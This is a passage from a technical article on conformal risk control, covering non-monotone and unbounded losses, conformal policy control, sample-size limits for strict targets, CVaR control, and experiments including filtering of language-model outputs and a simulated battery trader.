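The proof again begins with a threshold chosen from all n+1 cases in the bag. By construction, the bag's average loss is at most α at this threshold and at every more cautious one. Removing any case and reserving B in its place cannot make the rule less cautious, so the bag's average loss is also at most α at the threshold chosen without one fixed case, say case 5. That threshold depends only on the bag, so the expected loss of the new case there is at most α. The user's threshold is instead chosen without the new case. It differs from the threshold chosen without case 5 by ε on average, so the expected loss there is at most K·ε higher.

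The user needs both K and ε to know the size of the excess. Prinster and colleagues add that a user who knows K can lower the target enough to guarantee α exactly, whatever ε is.

The rule was tested on answers to medical questions, which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote and GPT-4o split into short claims. The system removed claims whose confidence score was below the threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false according to reference answers. Over 25 random splits, the average loss was at or below the target at every level tested. The system also kept at least as many true claims as it did with Learn then Test or with monotonised losses, and often many more.

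This is good evidence for the rule but not for the theorem. The share of false claims jumps whenever the system drops a claim, so it is not a smooth function of the threshold. On a finite grid, K is at least the size of a jump divided by the grid spacing, which can make the theorem's bound too large to be useful.

### Putting the threshold on the policy

A user often can't make a loss smooth, because it describes the outside world. A proposed protein either can be made or cannot, and no threshold changes that. Prinster and colleagues therefore let the threshold control the system's behaviour instead. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The developer has an old policy, whose risk is known to be at most α, and a new one that promises better results but may be unsafe. Conformal policy control mixes them by capping how much more likely an action may become:

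mixed policy ∝ min(new probability, c × old probability).

Suppose there are three possible actions, and the cap c is 2.

| Action | Old policy | New policy | After the cap | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The fourth column sums to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives the mixed policy. A very small cap reproduces the old policy, and a cap of 7 or more reproduces the new one. The system can choose an action by drawing from the new policy and accepting the draw with probability min(1, c × old/new), repeating until it accepts one. With a cap of 2, it accepts half of its draws.

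The calibration data come from the old policy, whose distribution of actions differs from the new policy's. The developer knows both policies and can therefore compute the likelihood ratio exactly and use it to weight each case. In the table, a past case with action 3 has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and one with action 1 has a weight of ⅓. The procedure raises c from its smallest value and stops before the weighted average loss, plus a weighted reserve of B for the new case, exceeds α.

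If ε is now the average relative change in c when one case replaces another, the risk of the mixed policy is at most

α + max(α, B−α)·ε.

The loss need not be smooth, because the formula for the cap makes the policy change smoothly with c. When α = 0.1 and B = 1, the excess is at most 0.9 points if one case typically changes c by 1%.

After the system has gone through several rounds of updates, the exact weights involve every ordering of the past cases. Prinster and colleagues approximate these weights in practice, but the theorem does not cover the approximation. The theorem also assumes that the situations keep coming from the same distribution, so conformal policy control corrects for changes in the system's own behaviour but not for users who change their requests in response.

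The largest experiment imitated molecular design but involved no real molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. An artificial test function with the structure of biological sequence problems scored them and marked some as infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share of proposals rose quickly to over 80%. Control kept this share near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.

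In another test, a model chose its own training examples from three data sets, with a 20% limit on choices that broke an artificial constraint. The procedure met the limit, and in some cases the resulting model predicted better than one trained without it. In a third test, the system searched for the maximum of a mathematical function with a 40% limit on infeasible points. It stayed well below the limit, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tested.

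These experiments suggest that limiting risk need not slow a search down. They provide little evidence about safety, because a system allowed to fail 20% to 60% of the time can be calibrated from a modest number of failures.

### The price at a target of one in a thousand

A limit on serious harm is likely to be much stricter. Suppose the target is 0.1%, the loss is between 0 and 1, and the grid has 100 thresholds. If the loss is monotone, 999 calibration cases are enough for conformal risk control to choose a threshold below the endpoint, provided that none of them has a nonzero loss at that threshold. With the same 999 cases and a non-monotone loss, D is 5.6 percentage points, or 56 times the target.

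D falls to 0.1% only at about 3.2 million cases, where the lowered target α − D is zero. The user needs about 12.7 million cases to leave half of the target for actual losses.

Much of this correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for every loss varying as much as a fair coin flip, though rare losses vary far less. If the standard deviation is at most 0.1 at every threshold, the variance-based correction falls to 0.1% at about 110,000 cases. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, assuming this limit on the standard deviation requires knowing in advance that the risk is at most about 1% even at the least cautious threshold.

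A different rule can do better still. Let it accept a threshold only if no calibration case has a loss there, and otherwise return an endpoint where the loss is always 0. A threshold with a risk above r has no losses in n independent cases with probability at most (1−r)ⁿ. The expected loss is therefore at most

r + 100·(1−r)ⁿ.

With 15,300 cases and r = 0.093%, this is just under 0.1%. The argument is a sketch and does not come from the three papers, but it shows that a non-monotone loss does not necessarily require millions of cases.

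| Rule | Assumption about the loss | Cases before a 0.1% limit is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Monotone | 999 |
| Accept only thresholds with no losses | None between 0 and 1, safe endpoint | about 15,300 |
| Target lowered by the variance-based correction | Standard deviation at most 0.1 | about 110,000 |
| Target lowered by D | None between 0 and 1 | about 3.2 million |

The last three rules also need independent cases, and the two corrected rules need an endpoint whose risk is below the lowered target.

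Relying on stability is less demanding only if β is very small. The ImageNet estimate of 0.006 is small relative to a 10% target but would be six times a 0.1% target. The theorem for smooth losses also has a minimum sample size, because it requires the average loss to fall more than 1/(n+1) below α after the crossing. A nonnegative loss cannot fall below zero, so n+1 must exceed 1/α, which is 1,000 for a 0.1% target. This is the same scale as for a monotone loss. For conformal policy control with B = 1, the allowed excess over this target is almost exactly ε. If replacing one calibration case changes the cap by 1% on average, the theorem allows a risk of about 1.1%, eleven times the target.

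## Losses with no upper bound, or a very large one

The share of a tumour that a mask misses can't exceed 1, but a loss measured in money or injuries may have a huge maximum or none at all. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a guard holds back payments that look suspicious. The loss is the number of euros that a payment sends to a fraudster. At the safe endpoint, the guard holds back every payment and the loss is zero, if we ignore the cost of paying late. The company has a million euros in its account, so B is 1,000,000. The company accepts an expected loss of one euro per payment.

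### How the bound sets the sample size

Because conformal risk control reserves B for the new case, even a threshold at which no calibration payment causes a loss qualifies only if

B/(n+1) ≤ α, or n ≥ B/α − 1.

The company therefore needs 999,999 calibration payments. Some can be fraudulent, as long as the guard stops all of those at that threshold. If the guard lets through one fraud of 10,000 euros, the company needs another 10,000 payments. One reviewer spending a minute on each payment would need about eight years of full-time work to label a million of them.

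The number of clean cases needed depends only on the ratio B/α, so measuring the loss in thousands of euros doesn't change it. A loss between 0 and 1 with a target of one in a million also needs 999,999 clean cases. With 999 cases, the company could not set a target below 1,000 euros per payment.

Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2026) assume n ≥ B/α − 1 in the theorems of *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting*. For non-monotone losses, the correction D of Aldirawi and colleagues requires a number of cases that grows with the square of B/α. With 100 thresholds, reducing D to one euro would take about three trillion payments.

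### Why another rule would not help

No rule that works for every exchangeable distribution can reduce the 999,999. This follows by a simple calculation from Bai and Ramdas's condition that the held-out losses for any bag of n+1 cases sum to at most (n+1)α.

If a bag contains n harmless payments and one fraud of B euros that gets through at every threshold except the endpoint, holding out the fraud leaves a calibration set of n harmless payments. If the rule selects any threshold other than the endpoint on this set, the held-out loss is B. The other held-out losses are at least zero, so the condition requires B ≤ (n+1)α, or equivalently n ≥ B/α − 1. Conformal risk control needs exactly this minimum number of clean cases, and recertification cannot lower it.

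The bag may seem contrived, because it always contains exactly one fraud. With independent payments, the requirement is nearly as strict. Suppose a share ε of all payments are frauds of this kind and the rest are harmless. Let q be the probability that the rule leaves the endpoint when all n calibration payments are harmless. The calibration set contains no fraud with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, and the next payment is a fraud with probability ε. The risk is therefore at least

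q · ε(1−ε)ⁿ · B.

This is largest when ε = 1/(n+1), where ε(1−ε)ⁿ is at least 1/(e(n+1)), with e ≈ 2.718. A valid rule therefore needs

n+1 ≥ qB/(eα).

If the company's rule always leaves the endpoint when the data are harmless, the company needs at least about 368,000 payments. Assuming independence instead of exchangeability can reduce this number by at most a factor of e.

If the loss has no upper bound, the same formula rules out every useful method, because for any q above zero, a large enough fraud pushes the risk above any target. This holds even if the other payments aren't harmless. If a rule sometimes leaves the endpoint on some distribution, it will still sometimes do so after a tiny share of frauds is mixed in, because the calibration set may contain none of them. Those frauds can be large enough to push the risk above any target. A rule that is valid for every distribution must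 therefore always hold back every payment.

The idea behind this argument comes from a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which Angelopoulos and colleagues state for confidence intervals in their textbook. If a method gives a 90% confidence interval for the mean of any distribution that has one, with no limit on the values, then the interval must contain any fixed number, such as a billion, with probability at least 90%, whatever the data's distribution. This is because adding a tiny share of enormous values to a distribution can move its mean to a billion while leaving most samples unchanged. *Median Regularity and Honest Inference* (2022) also gives the mean as an example of a quantity that has no non-trivial finite-sample confidence interval without further assumptions.

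*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) shows that finite-sample inference becomes possible if the data cannot be negative, even when their variance is infinite. Losses usually meet this condition, but it only helps the company detect risk above the target. If the expected loss is at most one euro, a payment loses 1,000 euros or more with probability at most 0.1%, so a loss that large is evidence that the expected loss is higher. A run of small losses is not evidence that the risk is below the target, because a rare and enormous fraud may not have occurred yet.

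### Limiting what the system can do

The impossibility argument applies only if a fraud of B euros can get through. The company can rule that out by asking its bank to reject payments above 1,000 euros and having a person handle larger invoices. B is then 1,000, so 999 clean payments are enough.

Envelope CRC can use a smaller reserve if the threshold limits the size of payments. Suppose the guard also holds back every payment above 1,000,000 × (1−λ) euros. At λ = 0.999, the largest possible loss is 1,000 euros, so the reserve at that threshold is 1,000 euros instead of a million.

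The bound on the loss can also differ from case to case. The loss on a payment cannot exceed its amount, which is known in advance, so the rule can use the amount of the new payment in place of B. With 999 calibration payments that caused no loss, the guard could release a payment of 50 euros, because (0 + 50)/1,000 is below the target of one euro. It would hold back any payment above 1,000 euros. The rule needs no single bound for all payments, because the guard can identify a potentially disastrous payment by its amount before releasing it.

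These limits apply to each payment, so a fraudster could submit a thousand invoices for 1,000 euros each. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the total for a day and treat each day as one case. For many other harms, no limit is known in advance. The damage from a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader does with it, so it can't be calculated from the text alone.

### Transforming the loss

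In a footnote to the conference paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing an unbounded loss L with arctan(L). Arctan is increasing and stays below π/2, so the new loss is bounded above, and it is monotone whenever L is. They add that controlling the transformed risk "may be enough in practice".

The transformed risk gives almost no information about the original one. Suppose a payment loses a million euros with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is 1,000 euros, but the expected value of arctan(L), where L is the loss in euros, is only 0.0016. If every payment lost 0.16 cents instead, the transformed risk would also be 0.0016, but the expected loss would be 0.0016 euros.

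Transforming the target along with the loss doesn't help, because a system can meet the transformed target and still miss the original one. A target of one euro becomes arctan(1), or 0.785. A system that loses a million euros on half of its payments has a transformed risk just below this, although its expected loss is 500,000 euros. Any system that meets the original target does meet the transformed one, because arctan is concave for positive losses.

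What the transformed risk does limit is how often large losses occur. If it is at most α′, then for any amount ℓ,

P(L ≥ ℓ) ≤ α′ / arctan(ℓ).

With α′ = 0.01, at most 1.3% of payments lose a euro or more, and at most 0.64% lose a million or more. The second limit is still about half the first, even though the loss is a million times larger, because arctan is nearly flat for large losses, rising only from 1.47 at ten euros to 1.57 at ten million. The quantile version of conformal risk control is a more direct way to limit how often the loss exceeds some amount, and it at least lets the user choose that amount.

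### Capping the loss and limiting the excess

Another option is to cap the loss at some amount M and run conformal risk control on the smaller of L and M. The bound is then M, but the guarantee doesn't cover the part of a loss above M. With a cap of 400 euros, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million euros counts as an expected loss of 40 cents.

Capping the loss L at M works if the user also knows that the second moment, the expected value of L², is at most v at the least cautious threshold. For example, a fraud of 1,000 euros in one payment out of 10,000 gives a second moment of 100. Whenever L is above M, the excess L − M is less than L²/M, so the expected excess is at most v/M. This bound holds at whichever threshold the rule picks, because a monotone loss is never larger there than at the least cautious threshold.

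The user then runs conformal risk control on the capped loss with a target of α − v/M. The rule can leave the endpoint if

M/(n+1) + v/M ≤ α.

A low cap makes the first term small and the second large. The best choice is M = √(v(n+1)), which makes them equal and gives

n+1 ≥ 4v/α².

With v = 100 and a target of 50 cents, n+1 must be at least 1,600, and the cap at that minimum is 400 euros. The two terms are then 25 cents each, which uses up the whole target, so this many payments are enough only if none of them causes a loss.

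A slightly better inequality reduces the number to a quarter. Since (L − 2M)² is never negative, the excess is at most L²/(4M). The same steps give n+1 ≥ v/α², which is 400 in the example, with a cap of 100 euros. No valid rule can leave the endpoint with fewer clean cases. Suppose one fraud of 200 euros is placed at random among 399 harmless payments. The second moment is 40,000/400 = 100, as assumed. A rule that leaves the endpoint after seeing only the harmless payments can have a risk of 200/400, which is exactly 50 cents.

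With n+1 = 10,000, the reserve and the possible excess together take up 10 cents, which leaves 40 cents for the capped calibration losses.

The calculation also works for other moments. Ye and colleagues prove a limit on the excess whenever the expected value of Lᵖ is finite for some p above 1, and for p = 2 their formula gives v/M. If s is a known upper limit on the p-th root of that expected value, the best cap gives

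n+1 ≥ (s/α)^(p/(p−1)).

The table shows what this means for s = 10 euros and a target of 50 cents.

| What the user knows | Clean cases before the rule can leave the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Limit on the moment of order 1.2 | 64 million |
| Limit on the moment of order 1.5 | 7,999 |
| Limit on the second moment | 399 |
| Limit on the third moment | 89 |
| No loss above 10 euros | 19 |

The last row is the original rule. As p grows, a limit on the p-th moment becomes more like a limit on the largest possible loss. As p approaches 1, the number of cases grows without limit, because a finite expected loss, even one known to be below 10 euros, doesn't restrict how rare and large the worst losses can be.

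### Why data cannot supply the moment

Averaging the squared losses in the calibration set fails as a way to find v, for the same reason that estimating the mean fails. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is a million-euro fraud. These frauds add 10 euros to the expected loss and 10 million to the second moment. A sample of 1,600 payments contains no such fraud with probability 98.4%, so the calibration set would probably be as consistent with v = 100 as with the true value.

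Squaring the losses makes the problem worse, because rare, large losses contribute even more to the second moment than to the mean. A confidence bound for v would need an upper limit on L², or on some higher moment. That limit also has to come from outside the data, for example from an insurance contract that covers everything above a fixed amount.

Ye and colleagues studied losses for which large samples exist, using daily exchange rates, Bitcoin and other financial series. They estimated how fast the probability of a loss above x falls as x grows. If it falls like x^(−ζ), the moment of order p is finite only when p is below ζ, so they chose a p below the lower end of the confidence interval for ζ.

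| Data | Estimate of ζ | 95% interval | Chosen p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 3.58 | 3.12 to 4.11 | 2.5 |
| Other financial series | 2.87 | 2.43 to 3.39 | 2.0 |
| Bitcoin | 2.21 | 1.88 to 2.62 | 1.7 |

For Bitcoin, the interval includes values below 2, so even the second moment may be infinite. Ye and colleagues describe the choice of p as "a diagnostic choice, not a proof of moment existence". The estimate assumes that losses larger than any in the sample follow the same pattern as those in the sample. At most, it shows that a moment is finite, but the sample-size formula needs a numerical value for that moment.

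### A capped loss for financial forecasts

Ye and colleagues used a capped loss to calibrate forecasts of value-at-risk, the level that a day's financial loss should exceed only 2.5% of the time. A higher threshold raises the forecast. The calibration loss is zero on days when the financial loss stays below the forecast. On other days it is 0.025, plus 0.025 for each unit by which the financial loss exceeds the forecast, up to three units. The unit is the model's estimate of how far losses above the forecast usually exceed it.

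The bound is therefore 0.025 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.10. With the paper's target of 0.05, a single clean case is enough to leave the endpoint. One case is enough because the target is loose, and even the largest possible calibration loss on half of all days would meet it.

The best-performing version's forecasts were exceeded on 2.51% of days. Its score for overall forecast quality was 0.431, compared with 0.439 for the strongest alternative (lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues also report an average calibration loss of 0.050, at the target. This cannot be correct for the settings they list, because a loss of at most 0.10 that occurs on 2.51% of days averages at most 0.0025. The forecasts may still be good, but the experiment does not show that the risk limit is the reason.

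The theory also covers data that drift over time. The penalty for drift would be infinite for an unbounded loss, but capping the loss at M limits it to at most M·D, where D is the weighted sum of total variation distances. A higher cap increases this penalty but reduces the loss ignored above the cap. Choosing M to balance the two gives a total that shrinks like D^((p−1)/p).

For the company's payments with v = 100, a D of 0.01 gives a cap of 100 euros and adds two euros to the limit on expected loss. If D is a hundred times smaller, the addition falls to 20 cents, but the cap rises to 1,000 euros, so the company needs more calibration payments to benefit from the smaller drift. With p = 1.7, the order chosen for Bitcoin, the same reduction in D would cut the addition by a factor of less than seven, compared with ten here.

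### One-sided bounds for heavy tails

A known moment can also give high-probability control, without a cap. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, study non-negative losses with a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. For independent cases, their result implies that the risk at a fixed threshold is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than the average calibration loss plus

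s · ( p/(p−1) · ln(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p),

where s is again a limit on the p-th root of the moment. Aminian had proved the same inequality for averages earlier in 2026. Eshima and colleagues extend it to other functions of the data and to infinitely many losses at once.

The inequality works because the dangerous error is underestimating the risk. One enormous loss can pull the sample average far above the risk, but that only makes the user too cautious. Losses cannot be negative, so the average can be far below the risk only if the sample is missing large losses, and the moment limits how much those losses could have contributed to the risk.

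The formula can serve as the upper confidence bound in the method of Bates and colleagues. With s = 10 euros, p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the margin falls to 50 cents at just over 1,840 payments. Capping needs at least 399 payments, but it limits only the average loss over calibration sets.

Heavier tails make the margin shrink more slowly. Halving it takes four times as many cases when p = 2, eight times as many when p = 1.5 and 2,048 times as many when p = 1.1. The user still has to know s and cannot confirm it from the calibration data.

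### Convex losses and stability

Angelopoulos also applies his stability theorem to one class of unbounded losses, which must be convex in the parameter θ. This parameter may consist of several numbers. The rule picks the θ that minimises the average calibration loss plus the penalty (r/2)·‖θ‖², where r is a positive number chosen by the user and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The penalty limits how far θ moves when one case changes.

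Let ρ be the steepest slope of a case's loss as θ varies. The rule is then β-stable with

β ≤ 2·E[ρ²] / (r(n+1)).

The second moment of the slope replaces the loss bound, and this can be a much weaker condition. Suppose θ is a forecast of an incident's cost, and the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual cost. The loss has no upper bound, but its slope is never steeper than 1. With r = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases, β is at most 0.02.

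However, the guarantee is relative. The expected loss on a new case, including the penalty, is at most β above the lowest value that any fixed θ could achieve. If one incident in a million costs a billion euros, the expected loss rises by about 1,000 euros for every reasonable forecast. The lowest achievable value rises by the same amount, so the guarantee still holds, and the bound on β stays at 0.02 because the slopes have not changed.

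To turn this into a limit of α, the user would have to know the lowest achievable value, which is the mean of an unbounded loss. The slope can also cause the same problem as capping. If the loss is h·(1−θ), where θ scales down the harm h, the slope is h. The formula then requires the second moment of h, which is the number v that capping required and calibration data could not supply.

### Harm scales with a top score

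Reviewers often rate a language model's outputs on a scale with a fixed top score, such as 0 to 10. On that scale B is 10, so a target of 0.01 requires only 999 clean cases. But the top score covers every harm above a certain level. An answer that helps someone poison one person and an answer that helps someone poison a city's water supply may both get a 10.

If scores cannot be negative, a limit of 0.01 on the expected score means that at most 0.1% of answers get a 10, or an average of up to 1,000 in every million. The total damage from these answers depends on the average damage each one does, which the scale does not limit. Anyone who can set such a limit has a B for the damage itself and could have used it from the start.

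Scores below the top can also distort the average, because on many scales each further point stands for a much larger harm. Suppose a score of 2 means damage of about 100 euros and a score of 6 means a million. A system whose answers all score 2 has the same expected score as one in which a third of the answers score 6 and the rest score 0, but the expected damage per answer is about 100 euros for the first system and more than 300,000 for the second.

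The designer can fix this by making the scores proportional to the damage. If the smallest harm scores 1 and the largest 1,000,000, a target of 1 again requires 999,999 clean cases. Alternatively, the designer can keep the simple scale and separately limit how often the top score occurs. A limit of one in a thousand requires 999 clean cases. If a single such answer could do so much damage that only one in a million is acceptable, that limit requires 999,999 clean cases.

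## Controlling the worst cases instead of the average

A limit on expected loss permits a few severe cases if the others are mild enough. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a harm score of 0 with probability 0.98, 0.2 with probability 0.015 and 1 with probability 0.005. The expected score is 0.015 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.008, so the chatbot meets a 1% limit even though one answer in 200 gets the maximum harm score. A chatbot whose answers all scored 0.008 would have the same expected score.

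### Quantiles, CVaR and their relatives

The quantile at level β is the smallest value that the loss is at or below with probability at least β. (Here β is the tail level, not the stability constant used earlier.) The uneven chatbot's 95% quantile is 0 because 98% of its answers are harmless, and it would still be 0 if the worst answers did a thousand times as much damage.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average loss over the worst 1−β of cases. The worst 5% of the uneven chatbot's answers are the 0.5% that score 1, the 1.5% that score 0.2, and another 3% that score 0. The 95% CVaR is therefore

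(0.005 × 1 + 0.015 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = 0.16.

| Measure | Uneven chatbot | Chatbot that always scores 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0.008 |
| 99% quantile | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 95% CVaR | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 99% CVaR | 0.6 | 0.008 |

CVaR is never below the quantile at the same level, so if the 95% CVaR is at most 0.2, at most 5% of cases have a loss above 0.2. The limit also restricts how bad those cases can be.

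CVaR is a distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss, with weights that the user chooses. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, equal weights on those above level β give CVaR, and all the weight on one quantile gives that quantile.

An optimized certainty equivalent is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[φ(L − t)].

The number t is an allowance for loss set in advance, and φ penalizes losses beyond it. The function φ must be convex and never decrease, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or a kink there whose range of slopes includes 1). Taking φ(x) = x gives the mean, φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1−β) gives CVaR, and φ(x) = (e^(kx) − 1)/k gives the entropic risk, ln(E[e^(kL)])/k, in which the weight of a loss grows exponentially with its size. With k = 5, the uneven chatbot's entropic risk is 0.113, about 14 times its mean loss.

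### CVaR as an expected loss

Conformal risk control cannot limit CVaR directly, because a single case has no CVaR. Whether a loss of 0.2 is among the worst 1% depends on all the other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues left the problem open in the original paper. Yeh and colleagues solve it with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which is the optimized certainty equivalent above with the φ for CVaR:

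CVaR = the smallest value over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1−β).

For the uneven chatbot at the 99% level, the right-hand side is 0.8 at t = 0, 0.6 at t = 0.2 and 0.75 at t = 0.5. The smallest value occurs when t is the 99% quantile, but every t gives an upper limit on CVaR. The user can therefore fix t in advance and apply conformal risk control to the new loss

t + max(L(λ) − t, 0) / (1−β).

This loss is monotone whenever L is, because it never falls as L rises. Its bound is t + (B − t)/(1−β), which can be as large as B/(1−β). The usual theorem keeps its expected value at or below α, and the CVaR of the new case's loss is no higher than that expected value. The same argument works for any optimized certainty equivalent. It requires exchangeable cases and a known loss bound, but holds for any number of calibration cases.

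The choice of t affects how cautious the rule is. Suppose the user wants a 99% CVaR of at most 0.65 and has 1,999 calibration answers. At some threshold, ten of them score 1, thirty score 0.2 and the rest score 0.

| t | Average of the new loss, including the reserve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 |
| 0.1 | 0.745 |
| 0.2 | 0.640 |
| 0.3 | 0.685 |

The threshold passes only with t = 0.2. Trying all four values on the calibration set and keeping the best would invalidate the guarantee, because t would then depend on the calibration data. Yeh and colleagues instead use the training data to pick the t that permits the least cautious setting.

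If losses are never negative, t = 0 turns the method into ordinary conformal risk control on L with a target of α(1−β). This choice needs the fewest clean cases before the rule can leave the safe endpoint:

n ≥ B / (α(1−β)) − 1.

With B = 1 and α = 0.1, limiting the mean requires nine calibration cases with zero loss, limiting the 95% CVaR requires 199, and limiting the 99% CVaR requires 999.

Like the limit on the mean, this guarantee averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a CVaR above α.

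### A battery that can gain or lose money

Yeh and colleagues tested the CVaR rule on a simulated battery that trades electricity. A neural network forecasts the next day's hourly prices, and an optimiser plans when to charge and discharge. The operator carries out the plan at some fraction of its size, and a smaller fraction is more cautious. The loss is the money lost on the day's trades, so it is negative on a profitable day.

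This loss is not monotone, because halving a plan that would have lost 40 lowers the loss to 20, but halving one that would have earned 40 raises the loss from −40 to −20. The CVaR version avoids this problem when t is at least zero, because max(L − t, 0) is then 0 on every profitable day, whatever the size of the trade. Yeh and colleagues prove that the method works if each case's loss moves in only one direction, even if the direction differs between cases. The number t must be at least the largest possible loss at the most cautious setting, which is zero for a battery that doesn't trade.

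The data covered 2,189 days of prices from PJM, an American grid operator. Each of ten random splits left about 610 days for calibration and 440 for testing. With a CVaR limit of 10, the average CVaR on the test days was 7.0 at the 90% level, 8.1 at the 95% level and 6.6 at the 99% level. As the level became stricter, the operator's objective, which is profit minus penalties for wear and lost flexibility, fell from 35.6 to 21.5 and then to 9.0.

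At the 90% and 95% levels, the chosen t was at or near zero, so the rule was almost the same as ordinary conformal risk control with a stricter target and gains counted as zero. The freedom to choose t made much difference only at the 99% level.

The reserve also had a large effect at that level. Yeh and colleagues assumed that a full-size plan could lose at most 100 in a day. With a CVaR limit of 2 and 610 calibration days, the reserve alone restricts trades to about 12% of full size, even if no calibration day loses money. They based the 100 on the largest losses in their training and validation data, so it is not a true bound. They deliberately kept days with prices above $500 per megawatt-hour, which an earlier study had dropped, but a worse price spike could still cause a loss above 100.

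### Training the model through the calibration step

Conformal risk control normally takes the model as given, so a strict limit can make the output much less useful. Yeh and colleagues reduce this cost with conformal risk training, which adjusts the model to perform well after calibration. For tumour masks, each training step works as follows:

1. Split a batch of training images in two.
2. Treat one half as a calibration set and compute the lowest score that the mask accepts.
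3. Apply this cutoff to the other half and measure the share of healthy pixels in the mask.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that share, allowing for how the adjustment moves the cutoff.

The last step is possible because the cutoff equals the score of one tumour pixel, so the cutoff's derivative is the derivative of that score. A gradient from one pixel is noisy, so the method averages gradients over pixels with similar scores. After training, the method calibrates again on fresh images, so the guarantee holds regardless of how well the training went.

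The experiment tested this on polyp images with a limit on the mean false-negative rate, not on CVaR. It used 1,450 images for training, 400 for calibration and 338 for testing. The table gives the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked as polyp, averaged over ten splits.

| Limit on the false-negative rate | Original model | Ordinary further training | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
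| 1% | 84.1% | 81.1% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 58.0% | 38.5% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 15.2% |

The models trained this way missed 0.8%, 4.9% and 10.6% of polyp pixels on average. The last figure is slightly above its limit, but the rate varied by about two points between splits. Training improved the mask at the 1% limit, but it still covered nearly half of the healthy tissue.

For the battery, where the limit was on CVaR, conformal risk training improved the objective by 7% to 23% on average. Training the forecaster on the objective without the calibration step brought no improvement.

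### Tail limits that hold for most calibration sets

A company that calibrates only once may prefer high-probability control of the tail, which Snell and colleagues offered in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), before the work on CVaR in expectation. Their method computes upper confidence limits that hold for every quantile of the loss at once, then averages them using the weights that define the user's distortion risk measure.

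Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe two versions. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For independent cases, it implies that the share of calibration losses at or below any value differs from the true probability by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

for all values at once, with probability at least 1−δ. The upper limit for the quantile at level p is then the calibration loss at rank n(p + ε), rounded up. If that rank is above n, the limit is the loss bound B.

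With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ε is 4.3 percentage points, so the method treats the worst 4.3% of cases as if they had the maximum loss, B. Since the 95% CVaR averages over the worst 5%, its upper limit is at least 0.86 × B even if every calibration loss is zero. The other version uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which gives much tighter limits for the extreme quantiles. Both versions are valid at any sample size, but because they cover every possible weighting at once, they are more cautious than a user with one particular measure needs.

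Chen and colleagues instead estimate the chosen measure directly, as a weighted sum of the sorted calibration losses. For the 90% CVaR, this is the average of the largest tenth of the losses. They add a margin of 1.645 standard errors (for δ = 0.05), based on the normal distribution, and use the resulting upper limit to choose the threshold as Bates and colleagues do.

Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as finite-sample in their introduction, but their theorem is asymptotic. They prove that the chance of exceeding the target is at most δ in the limit as the number of independent calibration cases grows.

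They applied the method to toxic text to limit toxicity as people rate it, although the system in use has only a machine's score. For each prompt, a language model writes several candidate responses, and the filter keeps those with a low enough machine score. The loss is the worst human rating among the responses kept, or 0 if the filter keeps none and the system declines to answer. A stricter filter can only remove responses, so the loss is monotone even if human ratings and machine scores disagree badly.

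The test used 10,000 prompts, 6,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing, with 40 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B. The "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, not from people, and the machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

All three methods kept the average CVaR below targets between 0.15 and 0.35, at levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. The direct estimate came closest to the target and needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable response. Better agreement between the scores reduced the number of attempts further.

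The recommended way of running the system does not quite match the calibration. During calibration, a prompt counts as a refusal if none of its limited set of candidates passes. But Chen and colleagues suggest that the deployed system generate responses until one passes, so it answers some prompts that calibration would have counted as harmless refusals. To keep the guarantee, the system would have to build the same kind of candidate set and decline if nothing passes.

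A normal approximation is reasonable for the worst tenth of 6,000 prompts, which contains 600 prompts, but it can fail completely further into the tail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a loss of 1 and the others to a loss of 0. The 99.99% CVaR is then 1. A calibration set of 6,000 prompts has a 55% chance of containing no loss of 1, in which case both the estimate and its standard error are zero. The procedure would then accept this threshold for any positive target, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. The theorem rules out this example by assuming that losses have a continuous distribution. Refusals violate that assumption because they all have a loss of exactly 0, though this probably does little harm when they lie outside the tail.

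### Adjusting the threshold after every case

All the methods so far assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption and let an adversary choose each loss after seeing the current threshold. The system needs no calibration set, but it must learn the loss after every round. It keeps a threshold λ and a running guess c for the quantile. After each round with loss L, it does three things:

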